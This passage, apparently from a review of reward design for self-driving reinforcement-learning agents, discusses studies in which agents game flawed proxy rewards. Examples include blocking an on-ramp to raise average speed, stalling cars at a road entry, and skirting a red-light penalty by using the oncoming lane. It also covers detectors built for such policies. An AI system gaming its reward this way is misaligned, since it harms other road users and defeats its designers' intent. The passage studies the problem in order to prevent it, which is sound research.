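Trial and error may also explain why agents drive better than their rewards suggest. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. This removes the agent's worst habits, but only for the algorithm, training time and roads the team used while adjusting. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which gives it more time to find what the reward really favors. They accept tuning a separate shaping reward, or changing the reward because the designer understands the task better, but they object to changing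 the definition of good driving because a particular agent struggles with it.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this concern in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments confirmed that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it may not suit another. They found the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in each situation, although the algorithm maximizes the total reward over the whole episode. A designer might set a small penalty for a close pass and a small reward for each second of fast driving, without noticing that a few more seconds of speed can offset the penalty.

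Language models can now do this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model uses the results to revise it. The tasks are in robotics, not driving, but one result shows a similar problem. A robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. Many of these systems use the benchmark score to choose between rewards, so they are unlikely to discard a reward because it causes harm the score doesn't count.

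### What the rewards leave out

Although Knox and colleagues give no count for missing attributes, their appendix describes all ten rewards in enough detail to make one.

| Reward | Passenger comfort | Distance to others | Effects on others short of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Penalty for any acceleration or braking | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Steering penalty only | No | No |
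| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | No | No | Indirectly, by penalizing the sidewalk and opposite lane |
| Huegle and colleagues | Small penalty for lane changes | No | No |
| Isele and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Jaritz and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Penalty for steering against the route command | No | Indirectly, by penalizing the sidewalk and opposite lane |
| Min and colleagues | Penalty for lane changes | No | No |
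| *Learning Hierarchical Behavior* | No | Yes | No |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | No | Only through a lower desired speed near obstacles | No |

Only LeTS-Drive clearly includes ride smoothness in its reward, although the steering and lane-change penalties may also make the ride smoother. One reward includes distance to other vehicles, but none measures whether another driver had to brake, swerve or wait.

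The reward based on distance from other cars also fails the check on shaping. Knox and colleagues consider keeping away from other cars a rule of thumb for driving well, not an outcome that anyone wants for its own sake. But having to brake hard because someone cut in matters in itself, at least to the driver who brakes. A penalty on imposed braking should therefore pass both checks.

Designers who add that penalty must still choose its weight. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money and adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Designers could price a fright or a hard stop at what people would pay to avoid it, though the audit includes no estimate.

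In their 2024 review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues found similar gaps, but the two studies aren't independent, because the review includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined. Four of the reviewed papers extended the collision penalty to near collisions, and others used distance or TTC. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, such as TTC or headway. This would discourage some dangerous approaches, but it still wouldn't count cases where another driver brakes early enough to keep the TTC long.

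The review found no method for validating a reward other than the eight checks. Abouelazm and colleagues consider them hard to apply by hand, since nobody can work through every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. They propose using software that generates critical situations instead. The missing-attribute check is the easy one, because it mostly involves reading the list of reward terms and asking who is affected by what it omits.

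### A passenger in a hurry

None of the reviewed rewards adapted to the driving context. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, use one that changes with the passenger's wishes. A language model interprets a spoken request as "fast", "comfort" or "stop", and the system switches to the matching reward or driving policy. The car drives in SUMO on a city road with one lane in each direction, and the agent controls only its speed. The parts of the reward that differ between fast and comfortable driving are

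$$R_{\text{fast}} = 2f_{\text{TTC}} + 3f_{\text{headway}} + 3\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{limit}}}$$

$$R_{\text{comfort}} = 2f_{\text{TTC}} + 1.5f_{\text{headway}} + 1.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{limit}}} - \text{jerk}^2$$

A request for speed doubles the weights on headway and speed and removes the jerk penalty. Both versions also subtract 50 for a collision and 10 for speeding, running a red light, ignoring a pedestrian or stopping for no reason. Stopping properly at a light or crossing earns 2.

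The jerk penalty gives some protection to the driver behind as well as to the passengers' comfort. Passengers can reasonably give up their own comfort to arrive sooner, but the driver behind has no say in that choice. Suppose the agent is traveling steadily and then cuts its speed by 3 m/s within one second, the most it can do in a step. The jerk is 3 m/s³, so the comfort agent loses 9, as much as it earns in six steps at the speed limit. The fast agent loses nothing for the jerk, and the driver behind can't change lanes to get away from the agent.

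The reward has no term for the following driver's braking. Time to collision (TTC) and headway refer only to the car ahead, although the penalty for stopping without a reason does help following traffic. The passenger's request determines how much indirect protection the following driver gets.

The headway term may not protect the car ahead either. It is largest at a headway of about 1.26 s, but Braoui and colleagues include the length of the leading car in the distance. At 4.5 m/s, behind a car 5 m long, a headway of 1.26 s leaves a gap of only 0.7 m. The TTC penalty doesn't apply if both cars hold that speed.

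Read literally, the reward also fails the preference-order check. It subtracts 10 for every second the agent is stopped without a reason, so after six seconds the agent has lost more than it would in a collision. A car stopped in a traffic lane is more of a nuisance than a parked one, but most people would still prefer it to a crash.

Neither agent had a collision in its 25 test runs, but that would be unsurprising even if the true collision rate were several percent per run. The fast agent averaged 4.51 m/s and the comfort agent 4.40 m/s, a difference of 2.5%. Average headway was 3.0 s for the fast agent and 6.4 s for the comfort agent, while average time to collision was almost the same for both. A headway of 3.0 s is not tailgating, but the average could include short periods of it. The fast agent repeatedly braked and accelerated again, but Braoui and colleagues give an average jerk only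 for the comfort agent and no figures for the cars behind.

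## Rewarding the average speed of all traffic and blocking the ramp

None of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed measures whether another driver has to wait. A designer could try to fix this by rewarding the agent for the average speed of all cars on the road, which falls when the agent holds somebody up. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on this reward at a highway on-ramp, and some stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

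### Two ways to handle a merge

The experiment ran in Flow, a program that connects the SUMO simulator to learning algorithms. Most of the cars followed IDM. The learned policy set the acceleration of each remaining car based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

The true reward, which measures what the designer cares about, favored a short average commute without much acceleration. Pan and colleagues trained the agent on a proxy reward that replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars. Faster traffic usually shortens commutes, so the two measures seem interchangeable.

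Policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the highway cars slightly, like other agents that merge by making someone brake. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge. The highway cars no longer had to slow down, so the average speed went up, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

### Why blocking the ramp pays

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If the two stay put, the highway cars drive at 30 m/s. If they merge, all 22 cars slow to 26 m/s. The average speeds are

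$$\frac{20\times 30 + 2\times 0}{22} \approx 27.3\ \text{m/s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{22\times 26}{22} = 26\ \text{m/s}$$

Blocking the ramp earns the agent about 5% more reward than merging, but only when few cars are waiting. The average speed of all traffic is 26.1 m/s with three stopped cars but falls to 25 m/s with four, at which point merging earns more reward.

Average speed is a poor substitute for travel time because slowing any car by 4 m/s lowers the average by the same amount, while the effect on travel time depends heavily on how fast that car was going.

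| Change in one car's speed | Drop in the average of 22 cars | Extra time per kilometer for that car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 26 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 5 s |
| 10 to 6 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 67 s |
| 5 to 1 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 800 s |
| 4 to 0 m/s | 0.18 m/s | No limit |

Because average commute time is also an average, it can improve when a few people lose out, but only if they lose less time in total than the rest save. Over one kilometer in the toy example, blocking the ramp saves each highway driver 5.1 s, or 103 s in total. Once each of the two ramp drivers has lost more than 51 s, the average commute is longer than if they had merged, but the average speed stays higher however long they wait.

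Unlike most of the rewards in earlier sections, this one counted other drivers, and it gave every car the same weight. The agents still treated some drivers worse than a merely pushy agent would have, because the reward combined all cars' speeds, and small gains for many drivers outweighed a huge loss for a few. Studies that give surrounding cars a separate weight have a different problem, since they must decide how much other drivers matter.

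### Network size

Pan and colleagues varied how capable the agents were by changing the width and depth of their networks. In the four kinds of task they studied, including traffic, the largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In the merge, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell suddenly at the network size where the agents switched from merging to blocking. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

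Even very small networks could merge. Pan and colleagues chose a policy with a single hidden layer of four units as an example of acceptable driving in this task. They labeled 23 policies as clearly acceptable or clearly problematic, and seven were problematic.

It isn't obvious why network size should matter here, since holding the brake is one of the simplest possible policies and four units should be enough for it. The larger networks may have been better at finding this policy during training, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is the reason. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent.

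A related test kept the network size fixed and rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the traffic agents earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. This suggests that making agents more capable in ways other than enlarging the network can also lower the true reward.

The labels are somewhat subjective, because one of the researchers assigned them by comparing each policy's true reward with that of the others. Each estimate for traffic also came from only five runs. Still, a designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little reason to expect a larger one to park on the ramp.

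Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically, without using the true reward. Every ten steps, their detectors compared a policy's actions with what the trusted four-unit policy would have done in the same situation. Each detector's score was how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the ramp-blocking task, the two detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored 53% and 55%. A third, which used the range of the differences, scored 71%.

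### Four flawed traffic rewards

The average-speed reward was one of four flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested in traffic. Besides the merge, they used a bottleneck where the road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that they tested the lane-change penalty at the bottleneck and the other three rewards at the merge.

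| Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden change in behavior? | Hidden layers of the trusted policy | Problematic policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No | Two of 96 units | 7 of 10 |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes | Two of 64 units | 9 of 12 |
| Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes | One of 4 units | 7 of 23 |
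| Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes | Two of 16 units | 9 of 16 |

With three of the four flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, each time with a sudden change in behavior. It did not fall with the fourth, which had too small a penalty for acceleration. Two of the four rewards had a badly chosen weight, but only one of those two caused a drop, so it is hard to predict the outcome from the type of mistake.

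In the first row, seven of the ten policies were labeled problematic, although the second column shows that the true reward didn't fall as the networks grew. These results are compatible because the labels are based on comparing policies with each other, and a group can contain many poor policies without the larger networks being the worse ones.

The last reward excludes drivers outside the measured area entirely, so the time they spend waiting doesn't affect the score. Pan and colleagues compare it to a city that measures speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

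### Cars that never enter the average

A year earlier, Cui, Macke and colleagues had found another way to inflate average speed at a merge, in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021). In their simulation, the learning cars were on the highway and made up 10% of its traffic. The simulator tried to send 2,000 cars an hour down the highway and 200 down the ramp, so one car in eleven was meant to come from the ramp, as in the toy calculation.

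One policy controlled up to five of the cars at a time. Cui and colleagues trained it with three rewards and compared the results with traffic of only simulated human drivers.

| Reward | Average speed | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.3 m/s | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.3 m/s | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Flow's original reward | 19.0 m/s | 1,769 | 1,725 |
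| Number of cars leaving | 16.2 m/s | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The average-speed reward produced the fastest traffic, but 11% fewer cars got through than with human drivers. An agent can raise the average speed by slowing down just after it enters the simulated road, which keeps the cars behind it from entering. The average includes only cars on the road, so cars waiting to enter don't lower it.

Flow's original reward is also based on speed, yet it raised the number of cars getting through by 11%. One difference is that it squares each car's shortfall from a desired speed before adding the shortfalls up, which makes one very slow car count for more than several slightly slow ones. Leaving out its separate penalty for short headways, the speed part of the reward is

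$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_d - v_i)^2}}{\sqrt{n}\,v_d}$$

where $v_d$ is the desired speed, $v_i$ is the speed of each car and $n$ is the number of cars. In the toy example, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, blocking the ramp scores 0.70 and merging scores 0.87. This formula would therefore favor merging. It still leaves out any cars that can't get onto the road.

Cui and colleagues recommend measuring outflow, the number of cars that leave the road per hour. Keeping cars out eventually lowers outflow, and agents rewarded for it got 16% more cars through than human drivers. But outflow doesn't depend on which cars get through. The highway alone was supposed to receive 2,000 cars an hour, more than the 1,804 that left under the best reward, so an agent that shut the ramp and kept the highway flowing freely could in principle score higher. The results don't show ramp cars separately, so it isn't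 known whether they waited longer. Minimizing the longest delay of any vehicle would address this directly, but Cui and colleagues only mention that objective and didn't pursue it.

Outflow also failed as a training reward on a longer road modeled on Interstate 696 in Michigan. Agents trained from scratch on the whole road let 367 cars an hour through, compared with 937 for human drivers. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning on such a long road, where most cars are far from the merge and the effects of an action appear late. A policy they trained on the short road and used only near the merge let 1,017 cars an hour through.

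In a further experiment, each learning car received its own reward and acted on what it could sense nearby. When the reward was the average speed of all traffic, one car stopped on the highway and let the merging cars pass at full speed. Only 271 cars an hour got through, and the average speed was just 1.5 m/s, a poor result even by the measure the car was rewarded for. The car earned reward for as long as it remained on the road, so it had little incentive to leave, and training got stuck on this behavior.

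Two changes each fixed this on their own. A bonus for leaving the road raised the figure to 1,745 cars an hour. Replacing the shared reward with a purely selfish one, a small penalty for every moment a car spent on the road, raised it to 1,750, which is 12% better than human drivers. The best result, 1,797, came from combining the bonus for leaving with a reward weighted 80% on the selfish penalty and 20% on the average speed. In this simulation, then, rewarding cars for finishing their own trips quickly was compatible with improving the flow of traffic.

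### Staying close to ordinary driving

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose keeping the flawed reward but penalizing the agent for driving in ways that are rare among ordinary drivers. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic while people drive normally, because drivers rarely block on-ramps. It fails when training leads the agent into situations the designer didn't anticipate.

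They first found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes when a human-like policy controlled the cars. Pan and colleagues had found the opposite relationship in the merge, but they measured it over whole runs of agents trained on the proxy, including one from the first 1% of training. A designer who checks a reward only against recordings of normal traffic could therefore conclude that the reward is sound.

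Laidlaw and colleagues used IDM to generate examples of ordinary driving and trained a network to imitate them. This network is the base policy. The learning agent starts as a copy of it and then maximizes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

The first term is the proxy return of the agent's policy $\pi$, here based on average speed. The distribution $\mu_\pi$ gives the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each situation, with later moments discounted, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ gives the same for the base policy. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

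As a hypothetical example, suppose the base policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on the ramp. If the agent spends 0.2% of its time there and otherwise drives like the base policy, the square root in the formula is about 0.03. If it spends half its time there, the square root is about 16, so the penalty is about 500 times as large.

A road has too many possible situations to list, so the method estimates the ratio with a second network, which learns to tell moments of the agent's driving from moments of the base policy's. The more clearly a moment belongs to the agent, the more reward the agent loses for it. Training alternates between this network and the agent's.

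Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty that compares only the actions the two policies would choose in the same situation. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and values closer to zero are better. Each result for a trained agent is the median of five training runs.

| How the agent learned to drive | True reward |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.4 |
| Base policy only | −2.28 |
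| Average speed, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent blocked the ramp and did 25 times worse than the human-like driver it started from. With the full penalty, it did better than that driver and achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The simpler penalty did nearly as well.

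The result depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. At a quarter of the best value, the result was −54.4, hardly better than with no penalty. At half the best value, the median was good, but the runs varied so widely that one or two of the five had probably failed. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best value by using the true reward, which a designer who needs this method usually can't measure.

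One way around this is to set $\lambda$ to the value their theory gives, $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The correlation is usually unknown, but this value never exceeds $\sigma$. Using $\sigma$ itself gave −1.85 in the merge, which was worse than the best setting but still better than the base policy.

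Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that agents trained without a penalty would block the ramp, so these results don't show how often an average-speed reward leads to blocking. They used a network with four layers of 512 units, far larger than the four-unit network that merged normally in Pan and colleagues' work.

The method also protects other road users only from behavior that is rare in the base policy. Parking on a ramp is rare, so the penalty is heavy. If merging under the base policy routinely forces the car behind to brake, the agent can keep merging that way with almost no penalty. The published results combine all drivers into one total and don't include braking.

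### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

Learned driving policies have also controlled cars on a real highway, among people who had no part in the experiment. In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES sent 100 automated cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the jams that can grow from one driver's braking. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe the cars' learned controllers and call the experiment the largest field test of its kind as of 2023.

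The carmakers Nissan, GM and Toyota took part. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the organizers trained more than 150 drivers, who followed two fixed routes around a stretch of highway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes this stretch as 4.2 miles (6.8 km) long, with 276 cameras. Software turns the video into a record of how each vehicle moved, so researchers could observe the surrounding drivers as well as the test cars, which is rarely possible on a public road.

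Several of the researchers behind the controllers also worked on *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, which explains how to train such a controller on recordings from the same highway. The agent trains in a one-lane simulation that replays recorded trips. It observes the speed and distance of the car ahead, along with information about traffic further down the road, and learns to save energy by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. When 4% of the simulated cars used the controller, fuel use fell by more than 15% on trips with many waves. The controllers still worked when Lichtlé and colleagues added lane changes or removed the information about traffic further ahead.

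The available figure for the road test is similar. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), which summarizes a post by Berkeley researchers, reports weaker traffic waves and energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. The figure is second-hand, and the summary presents it only as something the tests "suggest". Traffic also varies from day to day, so it is hard to separate the effect of 100 cars from that of lighter traffic.

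If the savings are real, a policy trained to improve traffic as a whole benefited other drivers. This makes the test a useful counterexample to the blocked ramp, but the two situations differ in more than the reward. The learned controllers worked like adaptive cruise control and had people at the wheel. The one-lane simulation had no ramp, so a controller trained there could not learn to block one.

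The energy saving is also an average across all traffic. A car that smooths traffic may leave a longer gap than the driver behind would like, and that driver could lose time even if total fuel use falls. Comparing individual cars' travel times and braking in the camera recordings could show whether this happened.

Smoothing traffic doesn't require learning, either. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single Toyota RAV4, running a hand-designed controller in dense traffic on the same highway, could dissipate a stop-and-go wave locally. It is unclear how far back the benefit reached.

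## Drivers trained among other learning drivers, in racing and in traffic

Most of the agents in earlier sections trained among cars that followed fixed rules, so an aggressive agent rarely met an equally aggressive driver. In self-play, copies or variants of the learning policy also drive the other cars. If an agent cuts in on other cars, they will eventually cut in on it too, which might teach it to drive considerately even without a reward for doing so.

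### Sportsmanship on a race track

In racing, designers have tried to build good conduct into the reward. Gran Turismo Sophy is a Sony AI agent that races in a PlayStation game. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) reports that the agent beat four of the game's best human drivers in head-to-head competition. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on and passing opponents. It also had three penalties for contact: one for any collision, whoever caused it; one for hitting a car from behind; and one for collisions considered unsporting.

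The designers had to balance these penalties against the reward for passing. If the penalty for contact is too small, the agent can barge its way to the front, but with a large penalty for every touch, a rival can make the agent back off just by driving at it. Wurman and colleagues describe the rules of sportsmanship as important but under-specified, so a formula can only approximate what a race official would decide.

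Racing norms usually allow a driver to take the inside line and make a rival brake, but a commuter who does the same on a slip road is in the wrong. The incentives also differ. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss. Traffic is not zero-sum, because everyone can arrive on time or everyone can get stuck.

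### An input for aggressiveness

In *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander wanted to simulate drivers who negotiate with each other. They trained one policy, shared by up to six cars, on a single-lane roundabout with three entries. Each car could only accelerate at 1 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or hold its speed.

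Unlike most driving rewards, this one penalizes cutting in. A car loses 0.05 if it enters the roundabout less than three seconds ahead of a car already there, or if it follows another car by less than one second. It earns 0.001 for each step at its target speed, so one penalty cancels the reward from fifty such steps. It earns 1 for leaving the roundabout at the right exit and loses 1 if it crashes or runs out of time.

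The researchers controlled how aggressively a car drove by giving it a false deadline. During training, each car observed how much of its time limit it had used and how far it still had to go, and it learned to hurry when time was short. In the tests, the researchers kept the distance fixed and set the time input by hand, from 0 (plenty of time) to 1 (almost none). Average speed and the probability of an accident both rose with this input, as shown in a graph where each point is an average over 5,000 episodes. Nearly every trip succeeded at cautious settings. Values above 1, which never occurred in training, made the driving even more aggressive.

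The reward helps explain this. A crash and a missed deadline each give a reward of −1, so a driver that is sure to be late loses almost nothing more by crashing. Suppose yielding would make a driver miss the deadline, while pushing in has a 50% chance of ending in a crash. Yielding returns −1 and pushing in returns 0 on average. Ignoring the small penalties, pushing in has the higher average return at any crash risk below 100%.

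With aggressiveness fixed at 0.5, raising the target speed made the cars faster without lowering their success rate, so time pressure seems to have caused the accidents more than the target speed did. Bacchiani and colleagues also note that an aggressive driver may exceed its target speed to stop another car from entering, much like the Nvidia agent that learned to close gaps.

In a follow-up, *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari (2020) made aggressiveness part of the reward. They trained a new agent to enter the roundabout among cars that had already learned to drive there, and multiplied its danger penalties by 1 minus its aggressiveness.

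| Aggressiveness | Cutting in front of a car, per step | Following too closely, per step | Crash | Running out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.005 | −0.002 | −2.0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.0025 | −0.001 | −1.1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |

The aggressiveness setting therefore controls how much weight the agent's reward gives to the driver it cuts off. Above about 0.56, the agent loses less by crashing than by running out of time. The speed reward further offsets the penalties, because driving at the target speed earns 0.0045 per step, more than the penalty for cutting in at any aggressiveness above 0.1.

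The trained agent got through in 98.9% of trials, crashed in 1.1% and never ran out of time. A rule-based driver that entered only when the nearest car was at least 15 m away crashed about as often, in 1.2% of trials, but ran out of time in 15.7%. With a 25 m minimum, it never crashed but ran out of time in more than half its trials. When the researchers raised the trained agent's aggressiveness on a busy roundabout, it drove faster and succeeded less often, as in the earlier study.

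Capasso and colleagues suggest using high aggressiveness to break deadlocks on real roads, with a separate safety system to prevent collisions. Even with that system, other drivers could still have to brake, and the study's three outcomes (success, crash and timeout) don't include braking.

The agent's behavior also depended on the learning algorithm. When the researchers trained it with A2C, a close relative of their own algorithm, it learned to enter the roundabout regardless of other traffic. They later tested the same behavior as a baseline on an unfamiliar roundabout, where it succeeded in 67.6% of trials and caused a crash in the other 32.4%. Some of the successes presumably depended on other cars braking.

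### Why getting cut off doesn't teach an agent to stop

Suppose a driver who cuts in gains 2 points of reward and the driver behind loses 3. If every driver cuts in once and is cut off once, each ends up at −1, compared with 0 if nobody cuts in. But a driver who stops cutting in while the others continue ends up at −3, because each driver earns 2 more points by cutting in, whatever the others do.

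Ordinary self-play doesn't remove this incentive, even when a single network drives every car. The algorithm credits each action with the later reward of the driver who took it. A driver who gets cut off may learn to leave less room or brake sooner, but that driver's loss of 3 doesn't count against the decision to cut in, because a different driver made that decision.

Both drivers usually lose in a crash. If the other drivers are as pushy as the agent, they are also less likely to brake for it, so a tight cut-in is riskier. Self-play therefore gives an agent much more reason to avoid crashes than to avoid making others brake.

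*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested CoPO, a method that changes what each car is rewarded for. A car's basic reward depends on its own progress toward its destination and how its trip ends. CoPO mixes this with the average reward of the cars within 10 m, and an angle φ sets the weighting, as in social value orientation.

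In the example, if the driver behind is the only neighbor counted, cutting in is worth 2 cos φ − 3 sin φ. This is negative when φ is above about 34°, so an agent with a larger angle would stop cutting in. CoPO adjusts φ during training to raise the total reward of all the cars, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. The average angle started at 0, which is pure self-interest, and tended to rise during training, so some concern for neighbors helped the group.

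CoPO also indirectly penalizes a car for some of the braking it forces on others. A neighbor that has to slow down makes less progress and earns less reward, and CoPO passes part of that loss to the car that caused it. But a car following one second behind at 10 m/s is outside the 10 m radius within which CoPO counts cars as neighbors.

The researchers compared CoPO with self-interested learners in five simulated settings with 10 to 40 cars. They also trained cars on their neighbors' reward alone, and tested the trained policies in traffic where a scripted controller drove three quarters of the cars. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

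| Setting | Self-interested | Neighbors' reward only | CoPO | Self-interested, 75% scripted cars | CoPO, 75% scripted cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 65.7 | 73.7 | 50.5 | 71.3 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 57.3 | 86.1 | 40.2 | 84.7 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 | 64.9 | 70.0 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 | 49.7 | 38.5 |

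CoPO's clearest gain was at the intersection, where cars trained by the other methods tended to rush into the middle and block it. At the roundabout, its 3-point gain was smaller than the variation between its training runs. Cars trained only on their neighbors' reward did badly at the tollgate and almost never succeeded in the parking lot. Cars trained on the average reward of all cars had a success rate of 0% everywhere. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling how one car's action affects the average.

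Testing the self-interested learners among scripted cars showed how much they had adapted to each other. At the tollgate, their success rate fell by half. CoPO did much better among scripted cars in most settings, but it did worse than the self-interested learners in the parking lot.

CoPO's cars yielded, queued and sometimes reversed to make room, but they also kept cutting in. Peng and colleagues say cutting in benefits only the driver who does it and probably makes others brake suddenly. In one of their examples the other driver gives way, and in another it holds its course and the cars crash. The study counts successes and crashes but not braking, so it doesn't show whether CoPO's cars cut in less often than the self-interested ones.

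### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometers

CoPO's failure rates are far too high for a real road, so they may be due as much to short training as to incentives. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple removed much of that doubt in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* by training a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by that one policy.

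Each agent earns reward for reaching its goal and for driving centered and aligned in its lane. It loses reward for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for exceeding limits on its acceleration and jerk. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random between agents. Most learn some ordinary style of driving, some are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent knows its own weights but not those of other agents, so it can't assume that the car in front will drive carefully.

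This deals with one weakness of self-play, that copies of a policy can come to rely on each other's good behavior. But it doesn't penalize an agent for making another driver brake. The comfort penalty goes to whichever driver brakes, so when an agent cuts in, the driver behind receives it.

The trained agents took turns merging where lanes joined, sorted out occasional gridlock and turned around when an accident blocked the road. In self-play tests they drove more than 3 million km between incidents. They received no reward for taking turns, so some orderly behavior emerges from drivers pursuing their own goals.

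Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier results on each. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. They judged nine of these unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, and blamed the rest on pedestrians who walked into the car or on other drivers who ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator built on recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes (0.4%), and they judged the agent to be at fault in five.

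These are very good collision results, but IDM drove the other cars in both benchmarks, and IDM cars brake readily for any car that pulls in front of them. NuPlan's score also penalizes hard braking, so the policy's strong result there suggests that its own ride was reasonably smooth, but the score doesn't measure how smooth the ride was in the car behind.

### Who gives way

Agents that rarely crash with each other may still follow rules that no human driver would expect. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) looked for such rules in a smaller version of Gigaflow that they trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They hope to use the policy on Tartu's real streets.

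The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. The two would have collided if neither slowed down. None of the encounters ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance if each car were equally likely to give way, regardless of priority. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, its behavior changed in only one encounter.

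The cars' reward had no penalty for failing to yield. They could avoid each other without one as long as they all followed the same rule about who goes first, whatever that rule was. A person on the main road who expects the side-road car to wait would be following a different rule.

The car's behavior toward pedestrians was similarly mixed. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision without much delay, but most pedestrians would probably find it alarming. The researchers ran all these tests with the collision penalty at the highest value used in training, the setting at which the policy drives most carefully.

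On the CARLA benchmarks, the policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other drivers' cooperation among the policy's likely failings. In some runs, it pulled out to pass a car when another was coming toward it. It and the oncoming car stopped in time, but then neither gave way. In about 11% of the Waymax failures they inspected, the agent moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or from behind.

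It also found that the agent sometimes drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the red-light penalty applied only to crossing the line in the agent's own lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected.

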